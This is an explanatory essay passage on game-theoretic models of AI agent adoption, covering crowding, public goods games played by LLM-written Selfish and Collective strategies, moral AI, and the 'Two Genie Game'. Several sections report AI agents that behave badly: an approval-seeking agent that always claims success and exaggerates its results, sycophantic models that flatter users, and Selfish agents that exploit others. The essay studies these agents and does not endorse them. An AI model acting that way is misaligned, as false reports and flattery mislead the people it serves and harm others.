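In general, the maximising share settles at the initial payoff gap divided by the loss from full crowding, here 0.1/0.2. If the queue reduced the payoff by only 0.05 when everyone joined it, the maximising butler would still be ahead even if the whole town used it, and the satisficing one would disappear. For both types to survive, crowding also has to hurt mainly the maximising butlers. If they lowered the water pressure for everyone, both types would lose equally and the gap would stay the same. In a small town, chance would eventually eliminate one type even if both conditions held.

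*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* includes this kind of crowding, though it compares AI-assisted work with unaided work rather than two types of agent. AI-assisted work tends to look alike, so it loses originality, and value, as more people rely on AI. If x is now the share of people who use AI, their payoff is

π_A = b_a − c·x^α,

where b_a is the basic benefit of AI, c is the strength of crowding and α sets how quickly the loss builds up. People who work alone get b_h times their skill, which depends on practice as in Lambiotte's model but can't fall below a minimum η. They copy one another by the Fermi rule.

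As AI use spreads, crowding makes AI less attractive, while the loss of skill makes working without it less attractive. When α is 1, the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. For example, when b_h = 1 and η = 0.5, AI use settles at a third of the population if crowding is strong (c = 0.8) and b_a = 1.1. If crowding is weak (c = 0.2) and b_a = 0.9, a third is instead a tipping point. Above it, AI use spreads to everyone once skills have adjusted, and below it AI use dies out. These figures use the paper's simplified version of the model, which gives unaided workers the average skill of the whole population.

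The model also shows that a developer could weaken crowding by making AI outputs more varied. Widespread use would then reduce the outputs' value less and would be harder to reverse. Maximising agents that produced more varied results would likewise leave less room for a non-maximising rival.

### Can a maximiser avoid the crowd?

A maximising butler that knew the length of the queue would go to another shop whenever the cheapest one was too busy, so it would never do worse than the satisficing butler. But the butlers decide at the same time, so they have to predict the queue. Identical butlers all make the same prediction, which means they all turn up and create a long queue when they expect a short one, and all stay away and leave the shop empty when they expect a long one.

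In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied a problem of this kind with seven small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters. In each round, every agent decided whether to use a shared resource with room for C of them, where C ranged from 1 to 6. Each model predicted the next level of demand from recent levels. If demand stayed within capacity, agents that had used the resource scored +1 and the others scored −1. If demand exceeded capacity, the scores were reversed.

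Under these rules, an agent benefits from choosing differently from the others. Suppose six identical agents always act together and there is room for three. A seventh agent wins every round by doing the opposite, staying away when the six use the resource and using it when they stay away.

Johnson compared five populations. He calculated the results for the two simplest, which consisted of independent coin flips and identical learners. For the other three, he ran 20 simulations of 500 rounds at each capacity. Those three populations contained different language models, first without learning, then with learning, and finally with learning and a tendency to form groups.

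When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, choosing by coin flip caused the least overload. The identical learners caused the most, because they could all make the same choice at once. When there was room for more than about half, the two populations of varied models that learned did best, with almost no overload. Johnson reports that larger commercial models, including GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than the small ones in the same game. Newer models have replaced these, so the finding may no longer hold.

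The success of the coin flips is weaker evidence for simple agents than it looks, because Johnson set each one's probability of using the resource to C/7. This built in the capacity (C) and the number of agents (seven), which the other agents did not know. When the resource has room for one agent, seven such coin flips overload it about 26% of the time, compared with 91.5% in the population that formed groups.

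The agents in that last population that acted on their model's forecast, rather than against it, still won 84.2% of their rounds. In an overloaded round only agents that stay away can win, so at least about nine in ten of these wins came from staying away. A better forecast can therefore lead an agent to use a scarce resource less. The agents in these experiments chose at random with weighted probabilities rather than searching for the best action, and no users switched between them. The results therefore show how similar agents interfere with each other, but not which type would spread.

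A manufacturer with thousands of maximising butlers in one town could deal with the queue by giving each butler a time slot or having them break ties at random. Every butler could still search for the best shop.

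## What happens when an agent gains for its user at other users' expense?

When maximising butlers all go to the cheapest tea shop, it is mostly their own households that have to wait. But when a butler fills its kettle with the tap fully open, it lowers the water pressure for the whole street. The kettle case is a social dilemma, because each household does better with a greedier butler, but all of them would do better if every butler held back.

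### One pipe, many kettles

Suppose n households share a pipe, and every morning each butler fills its kettle either quickly or slowly. Filling it slowly costs the household $1 worth of time. It also improves the pressure, which is worth $2 in total, or 2/n to each household on the pipe. If n_c butlers fill slowly, a household gets

π = 2n_c/n + g,

where g is 1 if its own butler is fast and 0 if it is slow. Richard Willis and colleagues use the same payoffs in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, where the game is a "public goods game" with a multiplier of 2. On a street of four households the payoffs are as follows.

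| Slow butlers on the street | Household with a slow butler | Household with a fast butler |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.00 | – |
| 3 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 1 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 0 | – | $1.00 |

A household that replaces a slow butler with a fast one saves $1 worth of time and loses its own share of the better pressure, which is 2/n. If streets form at random, a butler that is always fast therefore has an average advantage of

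1 − 2/n

over one that is always slow. That is 50 cents on a street of four and 97 cents on a street of 64. A street where every butler is slow gets $2 per household and one where every butler is fast gets $1, whatever its length. Longer streets have just as much to lose, but each household has less reason to hold back.

The fast butler's advantage also stays the same however many butlers are slow, so the slow butler loses its users just as the satisficing one did in the copying model with a fixed payoff gap. At a selection intensity of 1, a slow butler's user who meets a fast butler's user whose lead is average switches with probability 0.62 if streets have four households and 0.72 if they have 64. As users switch, the average payoff in the town falls from $2 towards $1. Copying doesn't prevent this, because each user gains by switching.

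### Selfish and Collective instructions

Willis and colleagues tested what happens when language models write the agents' strategies. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for "Collective" strategies, which were to be altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial, and "Selfish" ones, which were to be individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish. A model described each strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. The program can use the number of other players who cooperated in earlier rounds, but not their identities.

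None of these programs is a maximising agent, because each follows fixed rules instead of searching for the best action as it plays. The experiment compares agents that look after the group with agents that look after their own user, so it is evidence about restraint towards others, not about satisficing.

The programs played three repeated games: the public goods game, the collective risk game and the common pool game. In the collective risk game, a disaster happens unless at least half the players pay 1 each. If enough pay, everyone receives 2, and those who didn't pay also keep their 1. The group does best when exactly half pay. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock that grows back. A player who harvests intensively takes twice as much as a restrained one, and if everyone harvests intensively in the same round, nothing is left to grow back.

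The instructions clearly affected how often the strategies cooperated. Willis and colleagues ran the strategies through every possible history of opponents' play in a four-player, seven-round game. In the public goods game, Claude's Collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its Selfish ones 8%. GPT's cooperated 67% and 9% of the time, and Gemini's 39% and 14%.

### What 512 users chose

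The 512 users in the simulation play in groups of either 4 or 64, then may copy one another's model and attitude, with a probability set by the Fermi rule at a selection intensity of 1. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so even the largest possible payoff gap gives only a 73% chance of copying. In each generation, a user's model and attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

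The table gives the results. Welfare efficiency places the population's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective agent | Welfare efficiency | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
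| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

In groups of 64, Selfish agents dominate all three games and welfare collapses. At 4% efficiency in the public goods game, the average household on the pipe gets about $1.04, when it could have had $2. The 23% efficiency in the collective risk game is no better, because a group in which nobody pays scores 24%. Efficiency in that game is measured from the worst outcome, in which almost half the players pay and still fail to avert the disaster.

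Random switching helps keep the last users of Collective agents. In the public goods game with groups of 64, a rough calculation suggests that a payoff gap of only about 0.04 would hold their share at 11%. The gap is probably so small because most Collective agents also stop cooperating when few others cooperate. They then behave much like Selfish agents, so their survival does little for the group.

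Much of the apparent success of restraint in the four-player common pool game came from one model, Gemini. Its Collective strategies had 43% of users and its Selfish ones had 41%. Gemini's strategies kept the stock in good condition whatever the mix of attitudes, so users who copied a successful neighbour were mostly copying Gemini. When Willis and colleagues raised the selection intensity to 4, 87% of users ended up with Selfish Gemini agents and only 12% with Collective agents of any model. Efficiency still rose to 94%, so an agent's label can be a poor guide to its effect on the group.

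Weaker selection left more Collective users. In groups of 64 at a selection intensity of 0.25, they made up 23% to 36% of the population, depending on the game, but efficiency was still only 19% to 26%. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of 4 changed very little.

An earlier version of the paper tested six models and reported that newer ones tended to produce worse outcomes when users asked for exploitative strategies. In the common pool game, three newer reasoning models came close to the worst possible result unless most users had asked for Collective strategies. The older Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7b, which don't reason before they answer, did better, though Mistral's strategies hardly changed with the instruction. Willis and colleagues connect the newer models' results with *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), in which Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models become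 free-riders in public goods games. But DeepSeek R1, which also reasons, was the most cooperative of the six in the public goods game, even when every user had asked for exploitation, so reasoning may make an agent greedier but doesn't have to.

### Agents that watch the others

If all the agents had been unconditional, the always-fast butler's 50-cent advantage would have driven out restrained agents in groups of four as well. Willis and colleagues suggest that Collective agents did better there because small groups sometimes consist entirely of them, and users then copy members of these successful groups. Such chance groupings can't be the whole explanation, because the formula 1 − 2/n already accounts for them, and the agents' responses to one another also matter.

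Under a strict rule, a butler fills slowly on the first day, and on each later day only if every other butler on the street filled slowly the day before. In a 20-day game on a street of four, a butler that always fills fast against three strict ones gets $2.50 on the first day. The other three then fill fast too, so it gets $1 on each of the remaining 19 days, for a total of $21.50. If all four butlers follow the strict rule, each gets $40.

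Let p be the share of households with a strict butler, and suppose the rest have butlers that are always fast. On the first day the strict butler is behind by 1 − 2/n on average. On each later day it is ahead by $1 if all n − 1 of its neighbours are strict as well, which happens with probability p^(n−1), and otherwise it is level. It does better overall if

19 · p^(n−1) > 1 − 2/n.

On streets of four, this holds when more than 30% of households have strict butlers. On streets of 64, it takes more than 95%. Strict butlers can persist in either case, but on long streets almost every household in town would have to start with one.

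The strict rule is also more likely to break down on long streets. If each butler had a 2% chance of filling its kettle quickly by accident, three neighbours would all be slow 94% of the time, but 63 neighbours would all be slow only 28% of the time. A more forgiving rule avoids this problem but gives a fast butler no reason to change. If three butlers hold back whenever at least one other butler did so the day before, the fast butler on their street gets $2.50 every day, or $50 over the game.

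The models wrote rules of both kinds. In the four-player public goods game, Gemini's typical Collective strategy came closest to cooperating only if all three opponents had cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's came closest to requiring only one to have done so. The example that Willis and colleagues print for Claude always cooperates if at least half of its opponents did in the previous round, and cooperates a quarter of the time even when hardly any did. GPT's typical Selfish strategy can also start cooperating, but only after two rounds of majority cooperation, and it stops for good after two poor rounds in a row.

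Gemini's Selfish strategies were the most willing to cooperate in the opening round, and Willis and colleagues consider this the main reason the strategies succeeded. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of these strategies still achieved good welfare, while groups of Selfish GPT strategies came close to the minimum.

The simulation leaves out several things that could help a restrained agent. Its players are anonymous and can't communicate, so nobody can acquire a reputation. Its users look only at payoffs, have no brand loyalty, and can switch agents freely. Some real users may also not want a selfish agent. Han and colleagues review experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, perhaps because a program commits them in advance and keeps them from reacting in anger. They also cite work in which delegation made people more selfish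 and even led them to cheat.

### People without an agent

Every user in that simulation has an agent of some kind. *Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2019) describes an older model that also includes people without one. Its 500 people meet in pairs, and each meeting is a new game with random payoffs and four possible actions per player. One player's gain is mostly the other's loss, although an average game leaves each player about 0.3 better off. People see the payoffs inaccurately, while an AI system sees them exactly and can predict what a person without AI will do.

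People could go without AI or adopt one of four kinds. Against a person without AI, Selfish AI takes the action with the highest payoff for its user, and Utilitarian AI takes the one with the highest total payoff for both players. NashEQ AI plays a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither player would gain by changing only their own action. Human Conscious AI tries to earn for its user without leaving people without AI worse off. People copied one another according to the Fermi rule, but someone without AI could adopt it only if their total payoff was at least 37, the price of a system.

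The Selfish AI displaced the other three, and the population settled at 54% using it and 46% using no AI. Adopters had an average total payoff of 370 and non-adopters −104. The average over the whole population was about 152, compared with 149 before there was any AI, so the AI had created almost no wealth and had mainly moved it from non-adopters to adopters.

Although the two options coexisted, they did not serve their users equally well. The 46% would have gained by switching but could no longer afford to. When Fernandes and colleagues made AI free, everybody adopted it, and 89% had the Selfish kind by the end of the run. The average payoff was then 150, because nobody was left to exploit.

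If everyone had used the Utilitarian AI, they would have averaged 378, slightly more than the winners got in the divided population. But it never spread, because it accepts losses for its own user whenever the other player gains more. A person without AI who plays against one of its users gets the benefit without bearing those losses.

Both of these agents maximise when they face a person without AI. They differ only in whose payoff they maximise, and that difference was enough for one to take over and the other to disappear. When agents leave other users worse off, changing whose interests an agent considers may matter more than replacing a maximising agent with a satisficing one.

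### One norm at a time

Fernandes and colleagues then offered each kind of AI alone, as if a regulator had banned the other three. The price was still 37.

| Only AI on offer | Share who adopt it | Average payoff without AI | Average payoff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NashEQ | 60% | 38 | 229 |
| Selfish | 25% | 31 | 510 |
| Human Conscious | 40% | 172 | 168 |
| Utilitarian | 0% | 149 | – |

Making AI free raised adoption of the NashEQ and Selfish kinds to 100%. Adoption of the other two kinds did not change, so price was not limiting it.

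Only the Human Conscious AI left both groups better off than the 149 they had before. When it meets people without AI, it tracks what they have received and what they would have received from another person. While they have received more than they would have, it considers only actions that give its own user a positive payoff, and picks the one with the highest total for both players. When they have received less, it requires a positive payoff for the other person instead. The agent thus satisfices for its user, accepting any gain, and maximises only among the options that pass this test.

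The Human Conscious agent stops spreading at 40% adoption because it also benefits people who don't use it. A person without AI gains from every Human Conscious agent they meet, while two such agents do no better against each other than two people would. As adoption grows, going without becomes more attractive, until both choices have about the same payoff. The resulting mix is stable, and nobody goes without because of price.

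Without the ban, when all four kinds were on sale, the Human Conscious AI lost its users to the Selfish one. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that only regulation could keep the Human Conscious AI in use, but they didn't model regulation itself. In their simulation, nobody can secretly modify an agent or buy one from abroad, and no regulator has to work out which kind an agent is.

### An agent that cannot defect

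Other people might treat a user better if they can see that the user's agent is restrained. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study this in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Users choose between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one, which does what its user wants. Each user sees the other's choice of AI before they play.

Some users are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but cooperate only if they expect the other side to do the same. Suppose each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population, since nobody can tell who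 they are. A moral AI removes this doubt, so two conditional cooperators who meet will both cooperate if at least one of them has it. With these payoffs, some conditional cooperators will adopt the moral AI as long as conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population.

Selfish users can also learn from the same promise whom they can exploit. If 30% of the population are conditional cooperators, about 53% of them adopt the moral AI. Selfish users then earn 1.64 on average and conditional cooperators 1.10. Ao and Wu assume that the type of person who earns more becomes more common over time, so conditional cooperators become rarer and demand for moral AI falls. Once conditional cooperators are down to one sixth of the population, nobody uses it. Everyone then defects and earns 1, so the decline stops.

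The moral AI dies out here because the kind of person who chose it becomes rarer, even though it was useful to those people and the others never copied one another's agents. This process is slower than users switching agents.

The result depends on whether users can avoid being exploited. Ao and Wu show that if people may refuse to deal with someone after seeing their AI, there is an equilibrium in which both selfish users and conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't. All users then earn the same, and conditional cooperators stop dwindling. But there are still other equilibria in which selfish users do better.

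### Would a satisficing agent hold back?

Unlike a Collective strategy, a satisficing agent gives up nothing for other people, but the two can behave alike when the harm comes from taking more than the user needs. In Willis and colleagues' common pool game, the full stock for four players is 16 units. Each round, a restrained player takes an eighth of the stock and an intensive player takes a quarter. If all four are restrained, each takes 2 units from the full stock, and the remaining 8 grow back to 16.

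An agent whose user is content with 2 can therefore take the restrained share indefinitely, in which case nobody could tell it from a Collective agent. But if it happens to consider the intensive share first, it takes that instead, because 4 is also at least 2. An aspiration-based agent with a range of 1.5 to 2.5 would turn down the 4 because it is above the upper limit.

In this game, if one player harvests intensively for a single round, the stock grows back only to 13.5 and a restrained player's share falls to 1.69. A satisficing agent that will not accept less than 2 must then harvest intensively too, which can speed up the stock's collapse just when restraint is most needed. If its user is content with 1.5, the agent can hold back, which protects the stock, until the stock falls below 12.

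Group size also affects whether restraint is worthwhile. In a group of four, if the other three players hold back whatever happens, the intensive player's harvest drops below 2 a round from the 13th round and settles at 1.78, less than the 2 it would have got through restraint. A maximising agent that looks far enough ahead would therefore have some reason to spare the stock. Among 64 players it would have almost none, because a lone intensive player can go on taking about 3.93 a round while the others' harvest falls only from 2 to 1.97.

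Being content with a fixed amount doesn't help on the street with the shared pipe. A fast butler always gets its household at least $1, so a butler with a $1 threshold can meet it every day without holding back. The threshold gives it no reason to make the sacrifice the neighbours need.

One of the programs that Willis and colleagues print uses a satisficing rule, and Gemini wrote it under a Selfish instruction. In the public goods game, the program starts by defecting and cooperates only after at least half the group has. It then keeps cooperating as long as its last payoff was at least 1, which is much less than the best available payoff, but it always defects in the final round. Four copies of it would defect in every round, because none would cooperate first, but it can keep cooperation going if other agents start it.

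In the four-player common pool game, an agent satisfied with 0.8 a round never abandons restraint, however long a single intensive player exploits it. Its household ends up with 0.89 a round, while the neighbour using the intensive agent gets 1.78. If the household sees this and copies whoever earns more, it will eventually switch to the neighbour's agent, even though its own was satisfied throughout.

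## Can reports of harm turn users away from an approval-seeking agent?

The 512 users who copied one another's AI assistants considered only their own payoffs and never heard from other people the assistants affected. In practice people talk, and an agent that harms others or misleads its own user may get a bad reputation.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a competition in which reports of harm could help a harm-reducing agent displace an approval-seeking one. The paper is a single-author preprint. Lewis-Sandy checked much of the mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this only confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

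### An eager butler and a careful one

Lewis-Sandy describes villagers choosing between two genies, but the example works equally well with two butlers. The approval-seeking butler does whatever leaves its household believing they got what they asked for, and it always claims success. Lewis-Sandy intends the approval-seeking agent as an extreme case of over-optimising for human ratings, not as a description of any real product.

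The careful butler can do as the household asks, refuse, ask a question, or propose a modified request. It estimates the harm from each move under four headings (greed, ego, aggression and deceit, which Lewis-Sandy takes from Jain ethics), combines the four estimates into a weighted score, and makes the move with the lowest score. The penalty for asking or proposing again grows each time, so the deliberation eventually ends. Because the butler can always refuse or grant the original request, its final choice never scores worse than either.

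The careful butler is not a satisficing agent, because looking for the lowest harm score is a form of maximising. The two butlers differ in their objectives. The model is relevant to satisficing agents only to the extent that they also do less harm and give their users less.

The results rest on five main assumptions. Users can tell in hindsight when a butler did not really do what they asked, and they tell one another about it. The community's record of harm only grows, and once it is long enough, people see a pattern instead of isolated accidents. Everyone hears from a representative sample of users, so only each butler's overall share of users matters. (If people keep hearing the same stories from the same friends, the community's effective size is smaller than its actual size.) Finally, the community uses up a resource that never recovers, such as computing power or patience, and the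 careful butler has to win before it runs out.

### What each butler seems to be worth

Let X be the share of households with the careful butler. If households learn the truth about both butlers at the same point and never forget it, the careful butler's perceived advantage is

G(X) = u + W − M − B + (A + B) · s(X).

- u is the difference in what the household itself really gets. It is usually negative, because the careful butler sometimes refuses.
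- W is the value that households place on the harm the careful butler spares other people.
- M is the amount by which the approval-seeking butler exaggerates its results.
- B is the amount by which uninformed households underrate the careful butler, whose questions look like stalling.
- A is the part of the exaggeration that other people's testimony can expose.
- s(X) is the share of households that have heard enough to judge both butlers better.

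Each household becomes aware once the share of careful butlers reaches its personal threshold. Some people need to hear far more than others, so Lewis-Sandy uses long-tailed distributions of thresholds. One of these has a median threshold of 30% and gives the share of aware households as s(X) = X²/(0.3² + X²), where X is the share of careful butlers.

In the paper's main case, the careful butler is slightly less useful to its own household. If we measure everything in units of the exaggeration, then M = 1, u = −0.1, W = 1, B = 0.3 and A = 0.8, and the formula becomes

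G(X) = −0.4 + 1.1 · s(X).

The careful butler starts 0.4 behind. It catches up when about 36% of households are aware, which happens when 23% of them have a careful butler.

This formula does not include the record of harm, even though the model is about harm. Households become aware as more of their neighbours adopt the careful butler, however much damage the other butler has done. The value W also counts in full from the start, as if everyone already knew and cared how much each butler harmed other people. Testimony corrects only the exaggeration and the underrating.

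The result therefore depends heavily on how much users care about others. If W is 0.5 instead of 1, the careful butler must be in 64% of households to match its rival. If W is below about 0.39, it falls short even when every household has one. Completely selfish households would keep it only if it served them better than its rival by at least 0.29. Lewis-Sandy's result is consistent with the finding that considerate agents lose selfish users, because it assumes users who are far from selfish.

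### The critical share

Households copy one another by the Fermi rule, with G(X) as the payoff gap. Because this gap varies with X, the odds shift to favour the careful butler once it has enough users, whereas a fixed gap would favour the same butler at every step.

Lewis-Sandy's first main theorem shows where this happens, provided that the careful butler is behind when no household has it and ahead when every household does. Because its position relative to the approval-seeking butler never worsens as more households use it, there is a single critical share. Households tend to drift back to the approval-seeking butler if the careful one's share is below that level, and tend to move to the careful one until it has the whole community if its share is above it.

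A further condition is that the careful butler's deficit at any share below 50% must be no larger than its lead when the two butlers' shares are swapped. In the example, it is 0.29 behind with 10% of households and 0.59 ahead with 90%, so the condition holds there. This makes the careful butler "favoured", meaning that a single careful butler among approval-seeking ones is more likely to take over than a single approval-seeking butler among careful ones.

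Being favoured doesn't make a takeover likely. The table shows results of the copying process in a town of a hundred households with a selection intensity of 1.

| Households that start with the careful butler | Households aware at that share | Careful butler's perceived advantage | Chance that it takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.40 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 10% | −0.29 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 31% | −0.06 | 0.33 |
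| 23 | 37% | +0.01 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 50% | +0.15 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 64% | +0.30 | 0.99 |

A single careful butler has about a 1 in 3,400 chance, while a single approval-seeking butler in a town full of careful ones has a chance below one in a quadrillion.

Lewis-Sandy tried four families of threshold distribution and found the same general pattern in each. The balance between the two misperceptions mattered more than the choice of distribution. The careful butler was favoured across a wide range of communities only when testimony lowered the approval-seeking butler's reputation much more than prejudice lowered the careful butler's. When the two effects were equally strong, few communities favoured the careful butler.

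### Winning before the resource runs out

The timing depends on how fast the record of harm grows and how fast the resource shrinks. Suppose every request to an approval-seeking butler adds one unit of harm to the record, and people recognise the pattern at 1,000 units. If each request also uses one unit of the resource, the community needs more than 1,000 units, or the resource will run out before anyone sees the pattern. The size of the community doesn't change which happens first, because adding households speeds up both by the same factor.

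Careful butlers have a harder time taking over a larger town. Lewis-Sandy starts with a town that has only approval-seeking butlers, where now and then a household tries a careful one on a whim. In the example, it takes about 155 of these trials on average before one leads to a takeover in a town of 50 households, about 3,400 in a town of 100, and about 1.1 million in a town of 200. A larger town also uses up its resource sooner.

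The second main theorem combines these effects into a window for the effective size of the community, N. To guarantee that the careful butler is favoured, N must be greater than

1/(1/2 − X*),

where X* is the critical share. In the example this means at least four households. The upper limit grows only with the logarithm of the resource, so doubling the resource barely raises it.

The upper limit is discouraging for an agent meant for a mass market, but it applies to an agent that starts with no users. If the careful butler already has more than 23% of the users in a large population, chance hardly matters and the butler goes on to win. A large employer or a government could push it past that share by adopting it for many people at once. Lewis-Sandy doesn't model such a programme, but the 23% threshold indicates how large it would have to be.

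### After the careful butler has won

Lewis-Sandy's model has no mechanism for households to switch back to an approval-seeking butler once they all have the careful one. A household that tried an approval-seeking butler on a whim would almost certainly return to the careful one. This protects the community if the careful butler's idea of harm is right.

If the agent's measure of harm is wrong, the community is stuck with it. In Lewis-Sandy's example, the villagers tell the careful genie that they value honesty above all, so it looks closely for dishonest wishes and lets greedy ones through. The wishers are pleased, but the village slowly loses resources that everyone needs. The genie's score improves each time. Longer deliberation can add to the damage, because each step may reduce the harm that the score measures while increasing harm that it leaves out.

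Lewis-Sandy expresses the disagreement as an angle between two sets of weights, one for the careful butler's harm score and one for the community's values. The two sets agree when the angle is zero. In the paper's illustration, the guarantee that the butler benefits the community disappears at 45°.

A careful butler that is slightly less useful to its own household would lose its appeal before then. Given the numbers above and the worst case at each angle, it could no longer keep the whole town beyond about 29°. Lewis-Sandy calls this failure "loud" because the community keeps the approval-seeking butler and eventually notices the harm.

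The quiet failure requires a butler that households want for selfish reasons. Lewis-Sandy calculates that, in a typical community, a misaligned butler can do net harm and still be favoured only if its private usefulness exceeds its rival's by about 0.8 on the same scale. The quiet failure is therefore a danger mainly with agents that are both very useful and confident that they are harmless. Even a butler that shares the community's values can lock in harm that appears only after it has won.

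### Do users notice in hindsight?

The critical share also rises when testimony can expose less of the approval-seeking butler's exaggeration. It is 23% if testimony can expose 80% of the exaggeration, and 35% if it can expose only 40%. If testimony can expose less than about 14%, the careful butler can't keep the town's households even after winning all of them.

Experiments on sycophantic AI, which flatters its users or agrees with them too readily, provide a partial test. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then studied how flattery affects the person who receives it.

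In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Afterwards, those who had talked to a flattering AI rated their own behaviour as 25% more right than those who had talked to a non-flattering one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

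They also preferred the AI that had this effect. In both experiments, people rated the flattering AI's responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale in the live experiment. They trusted it 6% to 9% more, depending on the experiment and the kind of trust. People described the AI as objective or fair about as often whether it flattered them or not. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all and again finds that a single conversation can reduce people's willingness to take responsibility.

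For the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other AI to treat the user's actions as unjustified. Some of the preference may therefore have come from a dislike of criticism. People also answered the questions straight after the conversation, before the advice could go wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems by adding a neutral AI that presented several perspectives and by following 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about something possibly unwise they were considering.

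The flattering AI kept its appeal during that time. Its users consistently felt better understood than users of the neutral AI and found the conversations more helpful, and they felt more understood as time went on. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as close friends and family. The gap in favour of friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations.

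They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 points compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Hindsight can turn users away from a chatbot only if they connect the harm to it, and someone who finds their friends a little less rewarding has no obvious reason to blame a chatbot they enjoy.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels and in random order, and choose the one they most wanted to continue talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering AI. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This test resembles choosing between rival products more closely than separate ratings do, although each trial lasted only three turns.

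More flattery doesn't always bring more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with almost anything. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still answered correctly 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%.

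In the two user studies, 200 people discussed political questions with the AI and 198 wrote emails with its feedback. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. The two flattering versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users most of the time. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference.

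The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so there was little harm for these writers to notice. The agent that resisted pressure better had a real advantage, but it didn't show in the writing task. Developers who train for approval would have a reason to avoid that agent's manner, but no reason to make an ordinary assistant even more flattering.

People can judge a cup of tea in hindsight more reliably than they can judge personal advice. If an agent assures a user that they were right to shout at a neighbour, the user may never find out that this was bad advice, and may recommend the agent to others. Users' reports would then spread the mistake instead of correcting it.

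These experiments tested the effect of hindsight, but none showed participants a record of other users' experiences. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may change once they can see that an AI is flattering them. If so, outside information might change their preferences even though hindsight does not.

### When newspapers test the butlers

A newspaper could test AI agents and warn its readers about the bad ones. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, a paper by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues for a 2025 conference on artificial life, models this for AI products. In the model, developers choose between making a safe product, which costs more, and an unsafe one. The model classes products as safe or unsafe, regardless of how the agents make decisions.

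Users can adopt every product, adopt none, pay for a good newspaper, or follow a free one that guesses. The good newspaper identifies a product correctly with probability q. Users and developers each copy the more successful members of their own group.

A developer gains b_c from each adoption and pays c_c extra for safety. If a share x of users read the good newspaper, safety pays when

x · (2q − 1) · b_c > c_c.

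Only these readers reward safety, because everyone else adopts safe and unsafe products equally often. If the good newspaper is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), b_c = 0.4 and safety costs 0.1 (c_c = 0.1), at least 31% of users have to read it for safety to be worthwhile. If safety costs 0.2, the minimum rises to 63%. If the newspaper is right only 60% of the time, safety isn't worthwhile at a cost of 0.1 even when every user reads it.

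Users also need a reason to pay for reports of harm. Suppose the reports cost 0.1, a safe product brings a benefit of 0.4 and an unsafe one a loss of 0.8. Reading them is then worthwhile only when between 41% and 82% of developers make safe products. Users do better to adopt nothing below that range, and to adopt everything and accept an occasional loss above it.

This is why safety tends to come and go in the model. When many users read the newspaper, developers turn to safe products. Users then stop paying for the newspaper, unsafe products return, and users start reading again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found such cycles from many starting points, but 38.6% of the 1,172,286 starting points they tried led to a state in which every product was unsafe and nobody adopted any. In one case, the cycles persisted when half of the developers started with safe products, but the model ended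 in this state when 45% did. In simulations with finite populations, occasional random changes of strategy allowed users and developers to escape it.

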